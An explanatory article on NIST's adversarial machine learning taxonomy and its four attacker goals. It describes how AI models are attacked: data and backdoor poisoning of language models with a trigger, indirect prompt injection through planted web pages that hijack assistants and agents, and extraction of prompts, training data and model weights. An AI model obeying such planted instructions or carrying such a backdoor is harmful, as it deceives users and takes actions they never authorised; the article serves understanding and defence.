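# Attacker goals in NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy: availability, integrity, privacy and misuse

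## What NIST's taxonomy is and how it uses attacker goals

NIST AI 100-2, a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on machine learning systems and defines terms for them. It covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way these systems learn from data. One example is altering a stop sign so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit sign. Breaking into the server that runs the model is outside the field, and NIST leaves it to older cybersecurity taxonomies.

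The report has two final editions. The 2023 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024), is labeled E2023 but came out in January 2024. Its authors are Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, and Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of the company Robust Intelligence. For the 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute joined these four, two of whom were by then at Cisco.

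NIST describes the report as voluntary guidance, and according to a footnote in both editions, it has no legal force. But Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a slide deck from that spring, calls the report "a foundational standard" and expects it to help companies build products that check compliance.

### Five dimensions

Vassilev and his co-authors classify every attack by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

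The taxonomy classifies AI systems as either predictive or generative. Predictive AI, such as a spam filter, outputs a label, a score or a forecast. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and includes agents, which let a language model use tools and take actions. Each type has its own chapter and figure.

The taxonomy divides the machine learning life cycle into training and deployment. Data poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or changes training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. In evasion, the attacker modifies an input during deployment so that the finished model produces a wrong output.

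A goal, in this scheme, is the property of the system that the attacker violates. There are four:

- Availability breakdown means disrupting other users' timely and reliable access to a system's outputs or functions.
- Integrity violation means forcing a system to fail its intended task and produce output that serves the attacker.
- Privacy compromise means gaining unauthorized access to restricted information about the training data, the model, or material the model can read.
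- Misuse enablement, which NIST adds for generative AI only, means circumventing technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

Capabilities are what the attacker must control or have access to. NIST lists six for predictive systems. Four are control of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at deployment ("testing data") and the source code. The fifth is query access, the ability to send inputs and see the outputs. The sixth, "label limit", is actually a restriction, and describes attackers who cannot choose the labels on the examples they poison. The 2025 list for generative systems has four capabilities. It keeps control of training data, control of the model and query access, and adds resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the system will read while it works.

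An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from complete in white-box attacks to little or none in black-box attacks, with gray-box attacks in between. NIST studies white-box attackers mainly as a worst case for testing defenses.

### Reading the figures

Both figures organize attacks by the attacker's goal, with each goal at the center of its own circle. The ring around the goal shows the capabilities an attacker can use to reach it. Labels attached to the ring name the attack classes (types of technique, such as evasion), and each label is joined to the capabilities that class needs.

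In the figure for predictive AI, the path for backdoor poisoning runs from the attack's name, through training data control and testing data control on the ring, to integrity at the center. A backdoor is behavior planted in a model that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. For example, the target might be a model that reads road signs, and the trigger a small yellow square. The attacker needs control of training data to add pictures of stop signs that carry the square and are labeled "speed limit", which teach the model to connect the square with that label. The attacker also needs control of the inputs at deployment, which here means sticking a yellow square on a real stop sign. The attack violates integrity because the model then gives the answer the attacker chose.

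Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. They add that an attacker who controls the source code can plant a backdoor when the victim hires someone else to train the model. A variant called the clean-label backdoor doesn't require control of the labels.

The generative figure has a fourth circle, for misuse, and repeats more labels across its circles, which never overlap. Indirect prompt injection, for example, appears on several circles. In this attack, a third party plants instructions in material that a generative system reads while working. The attacker needs resource control, and the attack can serve availability, integrity or privacy goals depending on the instructions. The figure also attaches some labels to other labels. A jailbreak, a prompt from the system's own user meant to get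 past restrictions on its output, is one kind of direct prompting attack, and the figure links the two.

### The identifiers

The 2025 edition introduced an index that gives every goal and attack class a number with the prefix NISTAML. The first two digits identify the heading, such as NISTAML.02 for integrity violation, and a third identifies the attack class, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion.

| Identifier | Heading in the index | Classes listed for predictive AI | Classes listed for generative AI |
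|---|---|---|---|
| NISTAML.01 | Availability violations | 4 | 3 |
| NISTAML.02 | Integrity violations | 7 | 6 |
| NISTAML.03 | Privacy compromises | 4 | 9 |
| NISTAML.04 | Misuse violations | none | 1 |
| NISTAML.05 | Supply chain attacks | 1 | 1 |

NIST does not number attacks consistently by goal. Prompt injection is numbered .018, which should make it an availability attack, but the generative index lists it under all four goals. Model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model's parameters, has three numbers: .011 under availability, .026 under integrity and .051 under supply chain. An incident report that gives only ".018" doesn't identify the attacker's goal, so its writer has to add it. NIST has also posted a notice on the web page for Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 edition about an error on page x, where the index begins.

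### Where the goals come from

Three of the four goals are much older than the report. Computer security has long judged systems by confidentiality (only authorized people can read the information), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (users can get it when they need it). In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues explicitly base their goals on this triad, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality.

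Researchers had gradually applied the triad to machine learning. Marco Barreno and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), sorted attacks partly by whether they violated integrity or availability. Ling Huang and colleagues added privacy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011). Nicolas Papernot and colleagues described attackers' goals in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), and Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli used integrity, availability and privacy in *Wild Patterns* (2018).

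NIST's first attempt at a taxonomy drew on all four groups. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a draft numbered IR 8269, had branches for attacks, defenses and consequences, but no category for goals. The consequences were violations of integrity, availability and confidentiality. Privacy violations were a special case of confidentiality violations, for instance when an attacker obtains a person's medical records. Tabassi and colleagues knew that other authors treated these categories as part of the adversary's intent, but they deliberately classed them as consequences, arguing that an attack's results depend on the defenses it meets and may not be what the attacker wanted.

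### From draft to draft

NIST withdrew the draft IR 8269 on 8 March 2023 without finalizing it. It was replaced by a new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), which went back to framing the consequences as "attacker goals and objectives". The new draft did not yet separate predictive from generative systems, so it had one figure, three goals and four dimensions.

The final text of January 2024 introduced the separation, the second figure, the fifth dimension and a fourth goal, then called abuse. The March 2025 revision replaced abuse with misuse enablement, reworded the definitions of availability and integrity attacks, and added the index. It also replaced control of source code with control of the model among the capabilities for generative AI.

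NIST said at the time that it planned to update the report every year, but the next draft took about twenty months. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) was published on 9 November 2026 under a new number, SP 2400-102, and covers "SI systems" where earlier editions covered AI systems. NIST (2026) says in its announcement that SI is short for "Super Intelligence" and that the draft focuses on agentic systems and includes a new index of attacks on them. Attacker goals remain one of the organizing dimensions. NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026, so the 2025 edition is still the latest final version.

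It is harder to tell how widely people outside the project sort attacks by these goals. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) list the 2025 edition among the agency's resources on AI security, next to its planned security controls for language models and agents. NIST therefore treats the report as a standing reference, but the listing is weak evidence that anyone has adopted the four goals as working categories.

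### Objections to the design

The index is inconsistent in sorting attacks by goal. Alongside the four goals, its top level lists supply chain attacks (.05), which are defined by how the attacker gets into a system. An attacker might publish a pre-trained model with a hidden backdoor and wait for developers to build on it. Depending on the backdoor, the attacker could then violate the integrity of the developers' products, leak data from them, or switch off their restrictions.

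The best explanation for the index's fifth top-level entry, supply chain attacks, is that the index is for looking up attacks and their mitigations. Vassilev and colleagues present it that way, and attacks through suppliers do need their own mitigations, such as checking where a model came from and treating other people's models as untrusted components. Neither figure has a circle for the supply chain, and the passages that define the goals list only four. That is probably enough for a human reader to see that the supply chain is not a fifth goal. But Vassilev expects companies to build compliance software on the identifiers, and a program that treats the index's top level as a list of goals will count five.

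The short list by which many readers will know the taxonomy also mixes techniques with goals. A highlighted box in the 2023 edition gives the main types of attack as evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. Evasion and poisoning are techniques, while privacy and abuse are goals. The list omits availability, so it has no obvious place for the energy-latency attack, in which someone with ordinary query access sends inputs that slow a model down or increase its energy use. Poisoning can be used to attack either availability or integrity. The 2025 edition changed the generative half of the list to "poisoning, direct prompting, and indirect prompt injection", which are all techniques. NIST's release note for that edition still used the old list, with "misuse" in place of "abuse".

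The mixed list can be practical because defenders mostly choose countermeasures by technique. They filter training data against poisoning and train on adversarial examples against evasion. The chapter on predictive AI is organized the same way, with one section each for evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and each section includes the mitigations for its class. The list matches the chapter's structure, but a reader who takes it for a list of attacker goals will miss availability.

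A more basic complaint is that the taxonomy's "goals" are not always what attackers ultimately want. A spammer who gets past a filter has committed an integrity violation, but the aim is to sell something. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Giovanni Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and colleagues, makes the related argument that research on adversarial machine learning has drifted away from practice, where attackers weigh costs against rewards and often succeed with simple tricks. (A gradient is the mathematical signal that shows how to change an input so as to move a model's output.) Anderson also co-wrote both editions of the NIST report, which notes that stealing a model's parameters is often only a step toward another attack, although the taxonomy classes it as a privacy compromise in its own right.

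The taxonomy has good reason to classify attacks by the property they violate, since defenders can usually see the violation but not the motive. The operator of the spam filter can find out that the filter passed messages it should have stopped, and start repairing it, without learning who sent them or why. One motive can also lead to several violations. An extortionist might threaten to leak a company's training data or to bring its chatbot down, and the company would need different defenses for the two threats. The wording of the 2025 edition leaves room for a further aim behind the violation, since it refers to properties that attackers violate "in pursuit of their objectives".

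The defense works for deciding what to protect, but it doesn't help much with deciding how likely an attack is, which depends on who would profit and what the attack would cost them. NIST defines risk by both the extent of a threat and the severity of the outcome, and a list of violated properties helps mainly with judging severity. "Consequence", the term in the withdrawn 2019 draft, was better in this respect because it implies nothing about intent, while "goal" can lead readers to think the motive is already known.

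## Availability breakdown and integrity violation

Vassilev and colleagues rewrote the definitions of availability and integrity attacks between the two editions, and the new wording changes which attacks fit where.

### How the definitions changed

In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and his co-authors define an availability attack as an "indiscriminate" attempt to break down a model's performance once it is in use. This definition fits poisoning that makes a model wrong about everything, but not the energy-latency attack, which they also list under availability. A model under an energy-latency attack can still give correct answers, only more slowly.

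In the 2025 edition, an attacker causes an availability breakdown by disrupting other users' or processes' "timely and reliable access" to the system. This now clearly includes slowing a model down or disabling only a chatbot's web search.

The new wording fits poisoning less well. A poisoned model that is wrong half the time still answers every query promptly, so its users have lost access only if "reliable" means that the answers are accurate enough to be useful. Vassilev and colleagues seem to read it that way, since they still describe this kind of poisoning as degrading the whole model "in order to effectively prevent its use".

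In 2023, NIST defined an integrity attack as one that results in incorrect predictions. But a model poisoned in an availability attack also makes incorrect predictions, so only the word "indiscriminate" in the availability definition distinguished the two goals. The integrity definition was also hard to apply to generative systems, because a request for a cover letter, for example, has no single correct answer. The 2025 definition requires that the system fail at its intended task and that its output align with the attacker's objective, which excludes random errors that help nobody.

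### The spam filter

Poisoning a spam filter can serve either goal. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns from past mail how strongly each word suggests spam. Their attacker sends spam filled with ordinary words, and the filter learns from these messages to treat those words as signs of spam. When the attacker used a word list drawn from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and attack emails made up 1% of the training data, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. Users then have to search the spam folder for real mail or switch the filter off, which is a loss of availability.

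A spammer who wants to reach inboxes needs the opposite error. He has to violate the filter's integrity by getting messages with his own sales phrases into the training data as legitimate mail, so that the filter passes his spam but otherwise works normally. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers tried something similar on Gmail around 2016, sending millions of emails to poison its filter so that later malicious ones would get through.

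Nelson and colleagues also tested an attack that is harder to classify. The attacker wants to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sends spam containing words that the bid will probably use. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter's classification of the bid changed 60% of the time. Although the recipient never sees a message they needed, this can't be an availability attack under the 2023 definition, because it isn't indiscriminate. Under the 2025 definitions, it is arguably both an availability attack and an integrity attack, since the recipient loses reliable service and the filter makes the mistake the attacker wanted.

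Vassilev and colleagues are not entirely consistent here. Their section on availability poisoning includes an attack on intrusion detectors in industrial plants. The attacker imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor while the detector is being retrained, and the detector later fails to detect a real attack. Like getting one sender's spam through a filter, this belongs under integrity by their own definitions.

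### Choosing the poison

The simplest way to ruin a model's accuracy is label flipping, in which the attacker adds training examples with the wrong labels. It may take a lot of them. A more efficient attacker treats the choice of examples as an optimization problem with two levels:

- Outer level: choose the poison P to maximize L(V, θ*).
- Inner level: θ* is the value of θ that minimizes L(T ∪ P, θ).

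T is the clean training data, θ stands for the model's parameters, V is a set of test examples, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. The inner level is the victim's ordinary training, run on clean and poisoned data together. At the outer level, the attacker looks for the poison P that gives the trained model the highest loss on V. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model for every candidate P, so attackers use gradients to estimate how a small change to P would alter the trained model.

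In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) poisoned a classifier for handwritten digits. A single poisoned example raised its error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Such attacks may need full knowledge of the model and its data. An attacker without that knowledge can compute the poison on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that ordinary monitoring of accuracy usually detects availability poisoning. Defenders can also test each new training example and discard those that make the model worse, as Nelson's group proposed.

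An attacker can also poison the model directly. In federated learning, many clients train copies of a model on their own data and send updates to a server, which combines them. An attacker usually needs to control a large percentage of the clients to wreck the shared model's accuracy. In an integrity attack, however, a compromised client can boost its update to outweigh the others and change the model's behavior on a few chosen inputs.

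### Slowing a model down

Energy-latency attacks work through the inputs sent to a model and leave its training data unchanged. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2021) introduced them in *Sponge Examples*, whose title refers to inputs that soak up computing time. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its workload grows with the number of tokens in its input and output. Odd strings of characters break into many more tokens than normal prose of the same length, and some also lead to very long outputs. The attacker can find such inputs by sending a batch, keeping those that took longest, then mutating and recombining them to make the next batch.

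On language tasks, these inputs often raised both energy use and response time by a factor of 30. Against Microsoft's Azure translation service, response time rose from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000. Image models were much less affected because they do roughly the same amount of work for every picture. The researchers suggested measuring how much energy or time normal inputs use and cutting off any input that exceeds a limit.

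Whether such an attack breaks availability in the 2025 sense depends on how the service shares its hardware. A slow query on a shared server delays everyone else using it, but other users lose nothing if the query delays only the attacker.

### Evasion

Evasion is the standard integrity attack on a finished model. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, framed it as a search for the smallest change that produces the answer the attacker wants:

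minimize ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t

Here x is the original input, such as a photo, and f(x) is the label the model gives it. The attacker adds a change δ to make the model give the label t instead. The size of the change, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The result must also be a valid image. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any incorrect label.

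An attacker with full access to the model can use its gradients to find a solution, while one with only query access estimates the gradients from the model's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Real attackers don't need to make the smallest possible change to an input. Between July and December 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, or images of other people in order to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. A study of a commercial phishing detector, which the 2025 edition also cites, identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that the detector was unsure about. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. Vassilev and his co-authors seem to have recognized that minimal changes aren't always needed. In 2023 they wrote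 that evasion works with "only minimal perturbation" of the input, and in 2025 they added "often" before that phrase.

### Targeted poisoning and backdoors

Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on a few chosen inputs without affecting its other answers. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily by adding several mislabeled examples that resemble the target. Researchers therefore concentrate on attackers who can't choose labels. One method slightly alters a picture of a dog until the model's internal representation of it closely matches that of a particular cat picture. A human labeler correctly labels the altered picture "dog", and the trained model then classifies the cat picture as a dog.

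These attacks barely change overall accuracy, so the monitoring that exposes availability poisoning won't help much against them. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

A backdoor extends the error to any input that carries the trigger, such as the yellow square on a stop sign. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors planted in a pre-trained model survived fine-tuning by its users and even additional safety training.

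### Two hundred and fifty documents

In most backdoor research, the trigger makes a model give a specific wrong answer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used one that makes a language model useless, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. (One of its authors, Xander Davies, also worked on the 2025 edition.)

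The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. They trained three copies of each model and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual data, for a total of 72 models. They tested each model on 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how close to gibberish the output was.

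One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every model size. They worked even on the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and where they made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues had described the threat as a share of the training data, citing work in which an attacker needed to poison 0.001% of a web-scale dataset. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow, a percentage makes large models look safer than they are. The models tested were small by commercial standards, though, and producing gibberish is a simple behavior to teach. More complicated behaviors may need more documents.

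Souly and colleagues describe their attack as a denial of service, which is an availability attack. But the 2025 index lists backdoor poisoning under integrity, and for generative AI also under privacy, not under availability. It does list "data poisoning" under availability for generative systems, so the same attack with 250 documents can be classified under availability or integrity, depending on whether the person filing the report calls it data poisoning or backdoor poisoning.

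The definitions don't settle the classification either. The model fails at its task and produces the nonsense the attacker chose, which meets both conditions for an integrity violation. Whether other users lose access depends on where the attacker puts the trigger. Typing it into a private chat disrupts only that chat. If the attacker puts it on a popular web page, every assistant that has the backdoor and reads the page could start producing nonsense. The second case is clearly an availability breakdown, and the index should allow for it.

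### One web page, several goals

A planted web page can do similar damage without any poisoning, through indirect prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is reading as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them, so it may carry out a sentence on the page that is phrased as a command. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, among other targets, in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023).

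Suppose someone asks an assistant to compare two hotels, and the owner of one has hidden instructions on its web page. The owner could tell the assistant to finish a long, repetitive task before answering, which would stall it as a sponge example does, but without a search for odd strings. The owner could also tell the assistant that it isn't allowed to use its search tool, or have it replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets so that its next call to a booking service fails. Vassilev and colleagues class all of these as availability attacks.

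Now suppose the owner uses the hidden line to instruct the assistant to report that the rival hotel has closed, or to leave out a site with bad reviews. The assistant answers promptly but gives the user a false comparison, so this is an integrity violation. Every version of the attack requires the same access, which is control of one page. With a different hidden line, the owner could also try to extract the user's private data, which would be a privacy compromise.

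Some injected instructions both deprive the user of a function and mislead them. For example, an assistant that has lost its search tool may answer from memory and quote last year's prices. Vassilev and colleagues classify disabling search as an availability attack and hiding a source as an integrity attack, although both deprive the user of information. A user is more likely to notice a missing search tool than a missing source, and Vassilev and colleagues remark that integrity attacks through injection are often subtle, but neither definition includes how visible an attack is.

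### Hijacked agents

The injected sentence can lead an agent to take an action. Vassilev and colleagues describe hijacking as making an agent carry out the attacker's task instead of, or in addition to, the user's. For example, an agent sorting a user's email might read a message telling it to send money.

How often agent hijacking succeeds depends heavily on the attacker's effort. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. New attacks written for that model raised the rate to 81%. In a separate test, allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

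*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition to attack 22 AI agents. Entrants made 1.8 million attempts, and over 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. But when the researchers reused the best attacks on 19 models, nearly all the models broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 tries.

In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), Anthropic reported that new safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent from 23.6% to 11.2%. By November 2025, it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a different, harder test. All of these models have since been replaced, and the tests are too different to show a trend. A 1% success rate is still a risk when an attacker can plant the same instruction on thousands of pages.

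### Is "integrity" too broad for agents?

Penetration testers, who are hired to break into systems, usually count an attack as successful if it steals credentials or takes control of a server. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) argue that for AI systems, success should also include the "feasible induction of AI-governed behavior that violates one or more operational objectives". An operational objective is something the system must achieve or must never do.

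One example is an assistant that sorts security alerts for a company. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, causing it to downgrade a serious incident that it should have passed to a human. The attacker hasn't broken into any system, so a conventional test might not detect a failure. The failure would be obvious if the company already had a written rule that an analyst must approve any downgrade of a serious incident.

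Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a mistake as a penetration only if the tester shows a realistic route for the attacker and a violated objective. The tester also has to report how often the attack works, since a model may behave differently each time. They record a "behavioral susceptibility" instead if the attacker can influence the model but no objective is violated.

This is close to what NIST now means by integrity, as the 2025 definition already refers to a system's "intended objectives". But that definition is a problem for agents, because almost any successful attack on an agent makes it fail its task in a way that suits the attacker. If an attacker gets an agent to delete a company's files, that is an integrity violation, even if the company mainly experiences a loss of access. The index doesn't separate these cases much. Its single entry for "misaligned outputs", .027, covers both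 a misleading summary, which may waste a few minutes of a reader's time, and a hijacked agent, which may lose a company money.

Operational objectives would separate them but can't replace the taxonomy's goals. Every system has its own objectives, so two companies couldn't use them to compare incidents. Someone also has to write the objectives down in advance, and an attack that violates an unlisted one would go unrecorded. Staying online and keeping secrets are objectives too, so a taxonomy built on violated objectives would merge availability and privacy into one category. Allahbakhsh and colleagues support their proposal with a worked example, not with trials showing that testers who use it find more failures.

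The two approaches can work together. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for scoring the risk of attacks on machine learning, keeps integrity, availability and privacy as general categories, but each system's owner judges how much a violation of each would matter. Owners could judge this more precisely with a list of operational objectives. For agents, NIST could also divide integrity into false or misleading output and unauthorized actions, because an organization can often correct a bad summary before anyone relies on it but may not notice an unauthorized payment until the money is gone.

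## Privacy compromise

In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues define a privacy compromise of a generative system as unauthorized access to "restricted or proprietary information" about its training data, weights or architecture. The definition also includes unauthorized access to sensitive material that the system reads while working, such as the documents a company's chatbot uses to answer questions. The definition for predictive systems covers only the training data and the model, and refers to "unintended leakage" instead of access.

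In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and his co-authors listed the attacks that belonged to privacy compromise but didn't define the goal. For generative systems, they described the theft of emails and chat histories under the headings "information gathering" and "unauthorized disclosure". The 2025 edition has two new headings, "leaking information from user interactions" (.036) and "compromising connected resources" (.039). Connected resources are the mailboxes, files and databases that a model can reach. Most of the attacks were not new, but the definition now clearly covers them.

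### Four ways to learn about training data

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish several attacks on training data:

- Reconstruction recovers individual records, or parts of them, from statistics or from a model.
- Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data.
- Property inference reveals something about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of patients with a certain diagnosis.
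- Training data extraction gets a generative model to output text or images that it memorized in training.

Reconstruction attacks predate modern machine learning. If a company publishes the average salary of its ten employees, and then the average for the remaining nine after one leaves, anyone can work out what the departed employee earned. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that attackers can recover individual records by combining many such statistics. Attacks on models usually recover less. Model inversion, for example, can produce a typical image for one of a classifier's categories but not an actual training photo. Some attacks recover real records, but they need the model's parameters or, in one case, every training record except the target.

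An attacker can extract training data from a language model using only a prompt. The model continues whatever text it receives, so an attacker who supplies the words that came before someone's phone number may get the number. Researchers have recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by giving a model one sentence and then feeding its output back in. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers with more prior knowledge extract more data.

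*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) formally defines extraction as the model outputting any text from a protected set that the defender specifies in advance. For exact extraction, the set contains only the protected training data. For approximate extraction, it also includes close matches. Whether a leak counts as extraction therefore depends partly on how much rewording the defender allows for.

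Training data extraction is hard to find in the 2025 index. It is under .038, along with the theft of prompts and models. The entry for "training data attacks" (.037) sounds as if it would cover extraction, but in the body of the report that number marks a passage about poisoning.

### Membership inference, step by step

Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns the diagnosis. The simplest attack uses the model's loss, which is low when the model predicts a record well:

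1. Compute the model's loss on the record, L(x, θ).
2. Choose a threshold τ, such as the average loss on training examples.
3. Guess "member" if L(x, θ) < τ, and "non-member" otherwise.

This works because training lowers the loss on the training records, often more than on new ones. But some records are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. A language model will have a low loss on "Happy birthday to you" even if a particular greeting card was never in its training data.

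A stronger attack called LiRA sets a separate standard for each record. The attacker trains many "reference models", some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model's behavior resembles more. Training many language models takes a lot of compute, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested how well LiRA works without that constraint. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text.

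They measured success mainly by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. With the usual single pass through the training data, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

Earlier papers had reported AUCs of around 0.8 for attacks that needed less compute. But the members in those papers came from before a model's training cutoff and the non-members from after it, so the attacks may have been distinguishing old text from new.

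The results suggest that membership inference is a modest threat to language models trained on each text once, at least at the sizes tested. They are weaker evidence about extraction, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between a text's vulnerability to one attack and its vulnerability to the other. A developer who tests only for membership inference could miss text that the model will repeat word for word.

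### The limit set by differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of a computation. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let A be a training algorithm that involves some randomness. A is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for every set S of possible trained models,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. To apply this to membership inference, let D be the dataset that contains the target record, and let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to guess "member". The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, the chance that the attacker correctly identifies a member. The probability on the right is the false positive rate, the chance of wrongly calling a non-member a member. So for any attack, however clever:

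true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Suppose δ = 0 and the attacker accepts a false positive rate of 1%. With ε = 1, the true positive rate can't exceed about 2.7%, so the attacker misses nearly all members. With ε = 3, the cap rises to about 20%. When ε is above roughly 4.6, the cap exceeds 100% and no longer limits the true positive rate.

Vassilev and colleagues report that the US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, after studying reconstruction attacks on its own data. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, the formula gives no useful cap at any realistic false positive rate. The guarantee covers the worst case, and actual leakage may be much lower, so an attack on the census would not necessarily succeed. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring leakage directly, for example by planting artificial records ("canaries") in the training data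 and checking whether they appear in the model's output.

A smaller ε usually reduces accuracy. DP-SGD, the most widely used method for training models with differential privacy, limits each example's influence on the parameters and adds random noise. The noise also obscures some of what the model should learn.

Differential privacy doesn't stop model extraction, because it hides each record's contribution, not the finished model. A model that ignored its training data completely would have perfect differential privacy, but an attacker could still copy it by sending queries and recording the answers. Differential privacy also doesn't reliably stop property inference, because removing one record barely changes a property of the whole dataset, such as the share of patients with a diagnosis.

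### Stealing part of a language model

In model extraction, the attacker tries to learn a model's parameters or architecture, or to build a copy that behaves like it. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used the public interfaces of commercial models to recover their last layer (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

The last layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

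z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the internal state, a list of h numbers, and W is the matrix of weights in the last layer. The list of scores, z, has one entry per token, often tens of thousands in total, while h is often only a few thousand. Because each z is computed from only h numbers, at most h of these lists can be linearly independent. An attacker who collects more than h lists can count the independent ones to find h, the model's width. A standard technique for factoring matrices then gives W, up to an unknown h × h transformation.

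OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, not the scores themselves, but it let users add a bias to tokens of their choice. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with a fixed reference token, and repeated this until they had covered the whole vocabulary. OpenAI permitted the tests and confirmed the widths the researchers found.

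| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer and no immediate practical harm from exposing that layer. The finding mattered mainly because nobody had previously extracted exact parameters from a deployed model of this type.

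Liu and Moitra proved in 2025 that an attacker can learn any "low-rank" language model in polynomial time, according to *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026). Low-rank models have a simple mathematical structure that makes their predictions easier to reproduce from samples. The proof requires a particular kind of query, and polynomial time can still be far too long in practice, so the result doesn't show that anyone can copy a commercial model this way.

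An attacker can imitate a model's behavior without obtaining its weights. Zhao (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, covers distillation, in which the attacker trains a new model on the target's answers. Each query can look like normal use, so *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats detection as monitoring traffic for weak signals that add up over many requests. Vassilev and colleagues warn that well-resourced attackers can get around query limits and detectors.

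The 2025 index lists model extraction (.031) only for predictive AI, even though the figure for generative AI includes it and the text cites Carlini's attack on language models.

### Prompts and private files

Developers usually give a model a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't see. In prompt extraction, a user tries to get the model to reveal these instructions. This can be as easy as asking the model to repeat every sentence in the conversation. In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that a few fixed queries like this extracted more than 60% of prompts across all the models and datasets in one study. The 2025 edition limits the claim to "certain" pairs of models and datasets.

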